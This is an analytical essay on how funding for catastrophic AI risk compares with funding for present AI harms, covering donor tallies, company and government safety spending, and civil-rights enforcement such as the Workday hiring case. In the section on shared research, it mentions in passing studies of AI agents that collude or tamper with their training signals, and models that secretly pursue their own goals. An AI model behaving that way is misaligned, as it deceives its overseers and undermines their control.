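Concern about catastrophe might also bring in money for present harms. The ten foundations' 2023 commitment was one of several initiatives that Vice President Kamala Harris announced at the time of the AI Safety Summit in Britain, according to Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*. But if the foundations were already investing the $200 million, the summit may not have led to any extra grants.

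### Displacement without moving a dollar

Critics have a good reply to the argument about donors' next-best choices. Universities and governments can take on only so much work, so a donor can displace work on present harms without taking any of its funding. Suppose a computer science department can supervise ten new doctoral students a year, and five of them would have studied bias. A donor then pays for four places on catastrophic risk. If the remaining six students divide as before, only three study bias, even though total funding has risen and no foundation has cut a grant. The effect disappears if the donor also pays for enough new supervisors.

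Gebru's complaint fits this account better than it fits the claim about diverted grants. She says researchers could once ignore the people worried about superintelligence, but now have to either accept their views, because that is where the money comes from, or spend time dealing with them. One could test this by comparing thesis topics at departments that took catastrophic-risk money with those at similar departments that didn't.

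In policy, the scarce resource may be officials' time or seats on an advisory committee. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* also argues that the movement to build advanced AI uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups. If legislators accept a company's promises about future dangers in place of rules on hiring or lending, present harms get less attention from policymakers, even though the budgets of groups working on those harms haven't changed. Whether public attention is limited in the same way is a separate empirical question.

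Greenwood believes that this kind of displacement has already happened and that experienced technology experts are unemployed or sidelined. But Greenwood attributes the rise of catastrophic-risk advocates to their wealth and influence combined with President Trump's attacks on nonprofits and universities. Those attacks could have put the experts out of work regardless of what private donors funded. Separating the two causes would require comparing similar groups of experts who lost the same federal support but faced different amounts of competition from catastrophic-risk organisations.

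## The views that both agendas are underfunded, or that neither is

Some people reject the question of whether catastrophic risk or present harms are more neglected. One group compares funding for both with spending on building AI and concludes that both get far too little. Others think the real shortfall is in society's defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, most of which belong to neither agenda. A third group thinks warnings about catastrophe already attract too much money.

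### Both agendas beside the cost of building AI

In spring 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to $725 billion on capital projects that year, 77% more than the $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. Not all of it was for AI, but Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026) describes it as primarily for AI data-centre equipment. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their forecasts, and Microsoft lowered its own. By late October the total was $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) notes that this is nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

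Coefficient Giving's projected 2026 commitments to AI safety and an average year of Humanity AI's pledges come to about $1.1 billion, or 0.15% of the four companies' $730 billion in capital spending. Other donors, governments and companies also pay for work on AI risks and harms, but even if they spent four times as much as these two funders, the total would be less than 1% of that capital spending.

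The gap is smaller for research papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, estimates in *The state of global AI safety research* that about 30,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. A December 2024 update to ETO's *Research Almanac* put the number at 31,270 and left the share at 2%. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* gives shares of 5% for American authors and 1% for China.

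ETO defines AI safety broadly. Prominent topics include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). The 2% therefore covers parts of both agendas, so the share for catastrophic risk alone must be lower.

The 2% figure is also out of date. Safety articles roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, while AI research as a whole more than doubled, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, so safety's share was rising. At three leading machine-learning conferences, safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 1% in 2022 and 8.3% so far in 2026. A language model classified the papers for that count, which puts fairness research in a separate category. Conference papers are only part of AI research, so these shares don't continue ETO's series, but they suggest that 2% is now too low.

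In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) used a similar estimate, 1–3% of publications, to argue that society should change its priorities. In the version that *Science* published in May 2024, they asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The research problems they list include both reducing bias and testing for dangerous capabilities. They write that addressing ongoing harms and anticipating new risks is "not a question of either/or", but they don't propose how to divide the third between the two.

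### Why the ratio doesn't set a target

Spending on data centres buys different things from spending on research. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned 2026 spending to higher prices for memory chips and other components. That is about 25 times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year, but paying higher prices doesn't add computing power or make any AI system more dangerous.

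Data-centre spending can include safety spending, because some of the new capacity will run safety experiments. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that, in the starting scenario, uses 50% of its computing power to make AI more capable, 5% to make it safer and 45% to serve customers. In 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to four years of research on aligning superintelligent AI, which means making its goals match what people intend.

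It is an even worse guide to the size of present harms. *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, discusses systems that predict crime, insurance risk or child maltreatment. Most of these systems use simple statistical techniques that are decades old. A court could wrongly treat a defendant as dangerous because of a formula that runs on an ordinary laptop.

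Applying the one-third proposal to capital spending would give an absurd result. A third of $730 billion is about $243 billion. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing (an invented figure), that would pay for almost half a million researchers, compared with perhaps a few thousand in the field today. Bengio and colleagues were asking for a third of research budgets, a much smaller sum. They justified that share by the stakes and by comparison with what companies spend on making AI more capable, not by calculating the good it would do.

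Such a calculation would need inputs like those in Gan's model, which assumes a probability of catastrophe, an effect of safety research and a value for the services that customers would lose. In the main example, the company moves computing power from customers to safety research, with most of the shift early on. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive while the company develops its most advanced AI. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The scenario is built on people's judgements about risk, so these results aren't forecasts. Someone who starts with a 1% risk might reasonably choose a much smaller safety budget.

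The ratio would matter more if the need for safety work grew with the industry. Gan assumes that safety knowledge depends on safety research's share of computing power, not on the amount it receives. If that is right, a fixed safety budget buys less protection as companies build more data centres. But some methods may work on much larger models without much extra research, and for those the ratio is of little use.

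### The view that resilience is what's missing

In October 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that society systematically underinvests in protection against catastrophes, and they credited effective altruists with championing the issue. But they reject the case for existential risk from AI, meaning a risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. They think people who warn about it may be sincere but are wrong, and that the warnings make AI's real dangers harder to deal with. In their view, AI mainly amplifies existing risks.

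Their main example is pandemics. In 2019 a report convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50–80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1–2 per person per year. For 8 billion people, that would be $8–16 billion a year. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, but governments haven't implemented most of them. Leigh's lecture attributed this kind of failure mainly to free-riding, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward politicians more for relief after a disaster than for preparation.

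They think cybersecurity is in an even worse state. Companies and insurers keep losses from everyday attacks manageable, but an attack that shut down most of the internet could cost more than insurers could pay. By 2022, Lloyd's of London did not insure against severe state-backed cyberattacks.

This view changes which spending should count when judging whether a risk is neglected. If the worry is that someone will use AI to make a pathogen, the relevant spending includes disease surveillance, vaccine factories and hospital capacity. Grants labelled "AI safety" are a small part of that, and could double without closing much of a funding gap of billions of dollars a year. Research on whether a model secretly pursues its own goals might get very little money, but a donor who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't consider it neglected in the sense that matters for choosing the next grant.

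A funder can also support resilience without deciding how dangerous AI is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a programme to clean the air in public buildings would save 100,000 lives in a pandemic, and that the chance of a pandemic is 2% a year. The programme then saves an average of 2,000 lives a year. If AI raises the chance to 3%, the average rises to 3,000, but the programme would still save two thirds of those lives if AI added no risk.

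The disagreement is partly about whether such defences would hold against a very capable AI system. Cleaning a building's air helps against a pathogen whoever made it, but not if an AI system can also cut off the building's power. Bengio and colleagues include resilience among their research priorities, but expect AI systems eventually to get around defences that humans build. They think stronger defences will rely on AI, so researchers must first learn to make AI safe. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes their claim that people can treat "speculative" risks as a separate, lower-priority category.

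Narayanan and Kapoor would make resilience the main approach to catastrophic risk, according to oliviahelens's critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. If they are right about this, some spending on catastrophic risk could do harm as well as waste money.

### The view that catastrophic risk gets too much

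David Sacks, a venture capitalist, made a stronger claim in November 2025, while serving as President Trump's AI and crypto adviser. He blamed American distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). His source was Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She traces more than $1 billion to a few donors, of whom Coefficient is by far the largest.

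Her $1 billion total covers efforts to study or reduce the risk, so it is not a publicity budget. It also covers several years, and Coefficient now expects to commit as much to AI safety in 2026 alone. If Sacks's objection is to the amount of money, it is stronger today than when he made it.

Sacks still needs evidence that another dollar does little good or does harm. He argues that it does harm, because donors have paid for "propaganda" that reshaped the American debate. He cites polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. This is weak evidence, since the two countries also differ in their governments, media and economies. Comparing American opinion before and after particular campaigns would be more informative.

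Even strong evidence that the campaigns changed public opinion wouldn't establish that they were overfunded, because a donor who believes the warnings would consider the same result good value for money. Sacks's argument depends on the warnings being false or badly exaggerated, which funding totals can't show.

Coefficient replied that AI has enormous potential but also poses unprecedented risks, and that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. It added that much of its work focuses on technology and scientific progress because these have greatly improved people's lives. This answers the accusation that Coefficient is hostile to technology, but not the claim that its cause has too much money. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, answered the charge of propaganda more directly, telling Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job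 loss, not the dangers that billionaires talk about. If so, the donors' message probably isn't the main source of public distrust.

Sacks doesn't want the money to go to present harms instead. Roytburg describes him as a longtime supporter of an industry-friendly approach without regulation, so Sacks would presumably also oppose much of what Gebru and her co-authors want.

### What the two research fields share

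The funding dispute also rests on the assumption that the two agendas involve different work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) tested how much the two agendas' research overlaps by comparing 1,770 AI ethics papers from that field's two main conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers. The safety papers came from an earlier collection and from the publications of 35 labs and various individual researchers.

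The researchers first used software to find words and topics that tended to appear together, then drew up lists of risks and remedies for each field. One of them read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to three categories from its own field's list, then labelled the papers again using both lists. They treated an ethics paper that fitted a safety category, or a safety paper that fitted an ethics category, as evidence of overlap.

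Ethics papers concentrate on discrimination, and only they give much attention to algorithmic management at work or to people who can't challenge an automated decision. Safety papers deal with problems such as AI agents that collude or tamper with their training signals. Ethics researchers often involve affected people in their studies, which safety researchers almost never do.

The study nevertheless found seven kinds of risk that both fields address:

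- AI decisions that people can't interpret or explain
- poorly specified systems
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- opaque training data
- conditions that differ from those in training
- malicious use

It also found that the two fields share at least five kinds of remedies, including methods for learning human values and for explaining a model's output. The language of the two fields has become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers, although AI writing tools may account for some of the change.

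Research on a topic that both agendas share doesn't always benefit both. Ethics researchers often want an explanation that helps someone hold a system accountable after it fails, while safety researchers want to prevent the failure. A method that traces computations inside a chatbot might do nothing for a rejected borrower. The safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted also include a lot of work on ordinary technical faults, so they don't correspond exactly to research on catastrophic risk. Their analysis leaves out funding, and we can't tell from their paper counts how many dollars serve both agendas.

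Work that serves both agendas can be underfunded when donors are divided into two camps. Suppose one donor cares only about catastrophic risk and another only about present harms, and each has $1 million (all figures are invented). Each can fund either a specialised project that does 8 units of good for their own agenda or an auditing method that does 5 units of good for each agenda per $1 million. Acting alone, each donor chooses the specialised project, because 8 is more than 5. If both funded the auditing method, each agenda would gain 10 units instead of 8. The auditing method therefore gets nothing even though it is the best use of their combined $2 million, and a table listing only the totals for each agenda wouldn't show this.

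## Why tallies of the same field differ by billions

Two critics of the same donors published totals in 2026 that differ by a factor of 15. Nirit Weiss-Blatt estimated funding for work on existential risk from AI at $2.879 billion. In *The $43 Billion Machine*, the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, counted $5.9 billion already spent and another $37.8 billion pledged. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder in both tallies. Most of the difference comes from what each critic counted, so we have to break down both totals before comparing either with spending on present harms.

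### Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion

Weiss-Blatt's figure comes from *Nearly $3 Billion*, a map of the field's funding that she published on her site, AI Panic, in October 2026. Coefficient accounts for about $2.034 billion of it, or 71%.

The total adds up money over many years. To know how much work the field can do now, we need the amount that arrives in a given year. A cumulative total also doesn't shrink when a donor stops giving. According to Roytburg, the donors in Weiss-Blatt's earlier count included Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. His grants stay in a cumulative total even though he no longer funds anybody.

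Her successive totals don't measure how fast spending grew. In Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's AI debate, she put the money at half a billion dollars since 2014, and by November 2025 she put it at more than $1 billion. The latest figure is almost $1.9 billion higher, but the field didn't spend that much in eleven months. Some of the increase is money that funders expect to commit by the end of 2026, and this kind of map can also grow because its maker finds older grants.

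The $2.879 billion combines past grants, transfers to affiliates, recommendations to donors, and commitments for 2026. Past grants are the simplest to interpret. A transfer to a sister organisation doesn't yet pay for any research, and the same dollar may be counted again when the affiliate makes a grant. Donors may not follow the recommendations, and the 2026 commitments are forecasts.

To limit double counting, Weiss-Blatt left out $868.4 million that she considered overlapping or uncertain. Including all of it would raise her total by 30%, to about $3.75 billion. She was right to remove duplicates, but some of the uncertain money may be real, so the exclusion can only make her total too low.

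Coefficient Giving's figures roughly support Weiss-Blatt's. It committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Adding the $336 million that McAleese counted for earlier years gives about $1.7 billion, or $1.9 billion if his count stops before 2024 and that year has to be added. These annual figures may leave out grants for AI policy, which might explain much of the remaining gap with her total. If Weiss-Blatt used the 2026 projection, about half of her Coefficient total comes from that year alone, and grantees will spend a lot of it later.

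### The Bull Moose Project's $43 billion

The Bull Moose Project's $5.9 billion total almost certainly includes giving that has nothing to do with AI. Its summary attributes $3.9 billion in grants to Coefficient but doesn't break them down by cause. Forbes India's *Change agents*, a profile of Coefficient's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, reports that the largest share of their giving has gone to global health, including work on malaria, vitamin A deficiency and clean water.

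If Weiss-Blatt's map is right that Coefficient's AI money comes to $2.034 billion even with the 2026 projections, at least about $1.9 billion of the $3.9 billion went to other causes. The true amount is probably larger, because the Bull Moose Project describes the $3.9 billion as money already distributed, while Weiss-Blatt includes money that Coefficient hasn't committed yet.

Descriptions of the $5.9 billion total became less accurate as people repeated the figure. In *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, the group's president, Buzzetti, described the whole sum as spending "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". The report's own figure for political giving is $611 million, about a tenth of the total. A New York Post article, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, then used the full $5.9 billion as evidence that "doomers have been spending a fortune",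 which counted money for malaria treatment as part of a campaign about AI.

Other counts of whole funders have the same problem. Pirate Wires, an online technology and politics magazine, reports that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism deployed $1.25 billion in 2025. Coefficient's AI safety commitments that year were little more than a quarter of that. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* puts Coefficient's giving so far at $7 billion across all causes, more than three times Weiss-Blatt's figure for its AI funding.

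The error will probably grow because Coefficient's other giving is growing too. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient and its partner foundation had committed $4.5 billion for 2026–2028 to programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Someone who repeated the Bull Moose Project's count in 2029 could mistakenly include all of that money as AI safety funding.

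### Pledges that depend on a share price

The $37.8 billion isn't spending at all. It matches an estimate in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, from a publication whose primary funder is Coefficient. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Forbes estimated that each owned about 1.8% of the company, which investors valued at $380 billion in February 2026. That makes each pledge worth about $5.4 billion:

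**7 founders × $5.4 billion = $37.8 billion**

The result depends heavily on the company's valuation. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic could seek a valuation of more than $2 trillion when it listed its shares. With the same ownership, the same promise would be worth about $200 billion at that valuation. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, notes that Anthropic has since gone public, and asks how likely it is that leading AI companies will lose 80% of their value within two years. That would also cut the value of the pledges by 80%. The pledges' value could change this much without any change in how much safety research is going on.

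The pledges also do not specify a cause. The founders could give to AI safety, global health or a university, and some of the money might even fund work on present harms.

Stocks and flows are especially easy to confuse when the figures match. Buzzetti rounds the founders' pledges up to $40 billion, a one-time total. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) gives a figure of about $40 billion a year, which depends on two stock-market listings. Over ten years, the second figure would add up to ten times the first.

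The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, shows how much pledges and payments can differ. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion without giving a time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024, the latest year with public tax data, it paid out about $7.6 million. Just under $2 million of that went to two AI safety grants, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

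The foundation plans to give at least $1 billion in 2026 for purposes that include Alzheimer's research, jobs, children's mental health, model safety and preparation for biological threats. An analyst could reasonably assign some of this money to catastrophic risk, some to present harms and some to neither.

### Rebuilding a comparison

If we compare Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion with the $700 million in the two foundation commitments for public-interest AI, catastrophic risk appears to get about four times as much money. The table corrects that comparison one step at a time. The assumptions in the last column are illustrative, so the later rows show how much each correction can matter and aren't estimates of actual spending.

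| Step | Catastrophic risk | Present harms | Ratio | Assumed for illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals | $2,879 million | $700 million | 4 to 1 | None |
| Commitments for 2026 | $1,400 million | $140 million | 10 to 1 | Coefficient provides 71% of the 2026 money for catastrophic risk; the foundations' 2023 commitment lasts five years |
| Money paid out in 2026 | $710 million | $70 million | 10 to 1 | Catastrophic-risk funders pay in three equal annual instalments; foundations pay half of their average pledge |
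| Regrants counted once | $640 million | $60 million | 11 to 1 | A tenth of the catastrophic-risk money is regrants; $10 million of foundation money belongs to both pledges |
| Other purposes removed | $640 million | $30 million | 21 to 1 | Half of the foundation money has other purposes |
| Shared work split | $608 million | $62 million | 10 to 1 | A tenth of the catastrophic-risk money serves both agendas, and each gets half of it |

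Moving from cumulative to annual figures raises the ratio from 4 to 10 because catastrophic-risk funding has grown so quickly. The field spent a few million dollars in 2014 and funders expect to commit over a billion in 2026, so a simple average describes neither year well. If Weiss-Blatt's total covers the 13 years from 2014 to 2026, the average is $221 million a year, only 1.6 times the $140 million for present harms.

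The next step is to estimate payments instead of commitments. If each commitment is paid in three equal annual instalments, which is plausible given the length of Coefficient's recent large grants, payments in 2026 include a third of the commitments from each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Scaling up Coefficient's commitments in the same way as for 2026 gives whole-field totals of about $240 million for 2024 and $500 million for 2025. Adding a third of each to a third of the $1,400 million for 2026 gives payments of about $710 million.

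Here the ratio stays at 10 only because both sides fall by half. Correcting only the catastrophic-risk figure would reduce it to 5, and correcting only the present-harms figure would raise it to 20. The $70 million for present harms is also poorly supported. The Humanity AI grants identified so far total only $18 million, and if foundations paid out nothing else, the ratio would be 39.

Money often passes through several funds, so a tally can count it more than once. If Coefficient gives $10 million to a smaller fund, which then gives it to a laboratory, adding up both funders' grants produces $20 million, although the laboratory can spend only $10 million. Tallies of present-harm funding can also double-count money from the six foundations that belong to both coalitions.

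The last two rows show why mixed-purpose grants matter so much. Half of the foundation money in this example pays for things like arts programmes and library discussions, and removing it doubles the ratio. Moving $32 million of shared auditing and interpretability work to present harms then halves the ratio. That $32 million is only 5% of the catastrophic-risk money, but it is more than all the money left for present harms. When one total is much larger than the other, reclassifying a small share of it can greatly change the ratio.

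### What AI companies spend on safety

None of these figures includes what AI companies themselves spend on safety work, which may be more than any grant programme provides. Anthropic's draft prospectus didn't disclose how much the company had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express. But Anthropic has reported that in a sample week in July 2026, 6% of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety.

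That percentage allows a rough illustration. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* gives the company's computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026 as $8.95 billion, which includes the cost of serving customers. Suppose half of it paid for research and development, and the July percentage held throughout. Then:

**$8.95 billion × 50% × 6% ≈ $270 million in six months**

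That is about $540 million a year, not counting salaries, or roughly 17 times McAleese's 2023 estimate for all AI companies. The result is sensitive to the assumed 50%, and a single week in July may not represent the year. Still, one company's computing budget for safety could be almost as large as the $608 million in the last row of the table.

Even with a published figure, we would have to decide how to count research that also improves the product. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi finds that the company mostly treats alignment problems as ordinary technical ones, which makes it even harder to separate safety from product quality.

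The final ratio in the table depends on how the company's $540 million is classified, even though the amount spent is the same. Counting it all as catastrophic-risk spending would raise the ratio from 10 to about 18, and counting it all as product development would leave it at 10. If a quarter went towards present harms, such as stopping fraudsters from using the model, and the rest towards catastrophic risk, the ratio would be about 5.

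One might count only the work that a company would drop if sales were all it cared about. This is a good definition because it identifies the protection that customers don't pay for, but outsiders can't easily apply it. Even the company may not know which work it would drop when the same team improves a product and tests it for dangerous behaviour.

Companies also make some sacrifices for safety that never appear as safety spending. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to its prospectus. The company mainly lost time and possibly revenue, neither of which would appear in a research budget.

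### Government AI institutes

Government institutes are the other large omission. They test advanced models and research ways to make them safer, and their work often addresses both present harms and catastrophic risks. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced a team to study present harms from criminal misuse, including fraud and child abuse images. The institute also tests whether models could help someone build a biological weapon, a catastrophic risk. But the government said the institute would not focus on bias, so counting half of its budget as present-harm funding would overstate the funding for work on discrimination in hiring or lending.

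Suppose an institute spends $100 million a year (an invented figure). Counting all of it as spending on catastrophic risk would move the last ratio in the table from 10 to 11, while counting it all as spending on present harms would reduce the ratio to about 4. An even split would give about 6. As with the shared grants, the choice changes the smaller total by a much larger proportion.

Leaving out governments also makes some countries look as if they do almost nothing. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety groups in China have "basically no money", partly because charity rules make them hard to fund. The government therefore leads the work, and some companies try to sell safety as a service. A tally of private grants would miss this work and be close to zero for China.

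### Which errors have a known direction

Some of these errors consistently make catastrophic-risk funding look larger than it is. Two examples are counting everything a donor gives to any cause and adding unpaid pledges to past spending. Counting regrants twice has the same effect, at least when the comparison includes both Coefficient and the smaller funds it supports.

Uneven searching probably has the same effect. The catastrophic-risk side of the table starts from Weiss-Blatt's years of mapping, whereas the present-harm side starts from two public commitments and leaves out foundations that belong to neither coalition. Someone would have to map funding for work on bias, surveillance and fraud just as thoroughly to find out how much is missing.

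Leaving out company spending, government spending and shared research makes the total for AI risks and harms too small, but we don't know which agenda's total it lowers more. The ratio between the agendas could also be higher or lower depending on how quickly funders pay out grants. Collecting more grants from public databases wouldn't settle these questions, because the answers depend on payment schedules and definitions.

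Even under assumptions chosen to favour the opposite conclusion, the table shows more dedicated grant money for catastrophic risk than for present harms. Its lowest figure for catastrophic risk is $608 million. If we count the full $140 million average pledge, assume all of it goes to present harms, and add the $32 million of shared work, present harms get $172 million, a ratio of about 3.5 to 1. The two would be equal only if the present-harms count were missing about $440 million a year. The OpenAI Foundation alone could supply that much by spending 44% of its planned $1 billion for 2026 on problems such as AI's effects on children's mental health.

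## Civil-rights enforcement and other money that carries no AI label

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces American laws against job discrimination, received $435 million for fiscal year 2026, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026). That is coincidentally close to the $440 million a year that funding for work on present harms would need to match funding for catastrophic risk in the most favourable version of the last comparison. Tallies of AI funding leave the EEOC out because it isn't an AI programme. Part of its budget should count, because it protects people from biased hiring software, but much of the rest pays for cases about harassment, pay or pregnancy in which software plays no part.

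Money like this supports a good argument that present harms are not neglected. A ban on age discrimination applies whether a manager or a program throws away older applicants' CVs. Laws on consumer protection, credit and privacy work in a similar way. On this argument, people injured by AI can already turn to agencies, courts and lawyers, and a table of foundation grants leaves out nearly all of that help.

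### Old laws applied to new software

In 2022 the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, three companies that hired Americans to teach English online to students in China. The agency alleged that they had programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that the software had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants (EEOC, 2023). It sued under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967. iTutorGroup denied the allegations but settled for $365,000, or about $1,800 per applicant, and agreed to at least five years of monitoring.

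Many journalists called this an AI case. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw points out that the complaint described only a form that asked for a date of birth and a rule that rejected anyone above a cut-off age. Anyone counting AI cases has to decide whether such a simple rule counts as AI, but the applicants had the same legal protection either way.

From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. According to *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023), from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the system produced thousands of false matches and was more likely to produce them in stores in mainly Black and Asian communities than in mainly white ones. Employees followed customers, searched them and sometimes called the police. The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, brought its case without needing a statute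 about face recognition. It alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable precautions, such as checking the system's accuracy before using it, and had broken a 2010 order on data security. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected, along with any algorithms built from them.

Massachusetts brought its case against the student lender Earnest partly under disparate-impact doctrine, which makes a neutral-looking practice unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans scored applicants partly on the average default rate at their college. Two people with the same income and debts could get different scores because of how other students at their colleges had repaid. The settlement document,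 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, alleges that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised, and that Earnest failed to test its models for such effects. The state relied on its general consumer protection law and the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Earnest denied breaking either law, but in July 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 million and stop using the default rate, according to the office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025).

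Earnest must also test its lending models every year, keep an inventory of them and run an internal team to oversee them. A tally of present-harm funding would include these tests if a foundation paid for them, but it leaves them out because Earnest pays. The $2.5 million is a payment for past conduct, so it shouldn't count as funding unless the attorney general later spends some of it on protecting borrowers, which the settlement allows.

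### Private lawyers and the Workday case

In *Mobley v. Workday*, private lawyers are doing the work that agencies did in the other three cases. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports his claim that employers using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours. He and three other plaintiffs allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. The suit is the first to broadly challenge the algorithms behind AI screening software, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report.

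The case concerns three features of Workday's software. One compares the skills on a CV with those in a job posting, another rates how well an application fits the job, and the third searches an employer's past applicants for people to suggest. Workday denies the allegations and says that it tests its products for bias and that they assess applicants only on their qualifications.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's lawyers to notify applicants aged 40 and over that they could join the age claim. Workday had speculated that this group might number in the hundreds of millions, but Lin wrote in her order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". More than 15,000 people have since joined. In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California's employment law proceed, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants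 In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. That September the plaintiffs asked her to certify classes that could include millions of applicants.

On 10 November, Workday asked the judge to block the class action and break up the age group. It calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues that every employer sets up the tools differently, and that nobody has shown that the tools evaluated most of the applications. The judge had not ruled by late November. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

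That ruling could affect how much money goes to present harms. If Lin breaks up the group, its members can still sue individually, but few of them, like the borrowers in the earlier lending example, could expect to win enough to cover the cost. A lot of private legal work could then end even if no foundation cut a grant.

### How much of the EEOC's budget is AI money?

The EEOC doesn't publish a budget for AI cases, so in the table below we assume shares of 1%, 5% and 20% of the $435 million. We compare each result with the $62 million a year for present harms in the last row of the earlier table, where catastrophic risk received $608 million and the ratio was about 10 to 1. Those totals rested on illustrative assumptions, so the ratios below do too.

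| Share counted as AI-related | Amount per year | Compared with $62 million in grants | New ratio, catastrophic risk to present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4.4 million | 7% | 9 to 1 |
| 5% | $21.8 million | 35% | 7 to 1 |
| 20% | $87.1 million | 140% | 4 to 1 |

At 1%, the EEOC adds about a quarter as much as the $18 million in Humanity AI grants identified so far. At 5% it adds slightly more than those grants, and at 20% it adds close to the average of $100 million a year that the coalition has pledged. One agency's unlabelled money could therefore be much smaller or larger than all the dedicated money, depending on a percentage nobody has measured.

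Caseload data make the high figure hard to defend. The EEOC received 88,201 charges, or formal complaints, in fiscal year 2025. It breaks them down by statute, so the data don't show whether a person or a program made the decision. But its budget for investigating and resolving charges is about $228 million, or roughly $2,600 per charge. At that average, about 1,700 charges a year would have to involve AI to account for 1% of the agency's whole budget. If those charges cost ten times as much to investigate, 170 would be enough.

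There is little sign of so many cases. Boursorama reports that employers' use of AI tools has led to little litigation so far. Even before 2025, the EEOC had brought no lawsuits of its own over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), which evidently doesn't count the iTutorGroup case. The agency did file a brief supporting Mobley, but that would have used a tiny part of its litigation budget of about $81 million a year. Direct work on AI cases probably costs well under 1% of the agency's budget.

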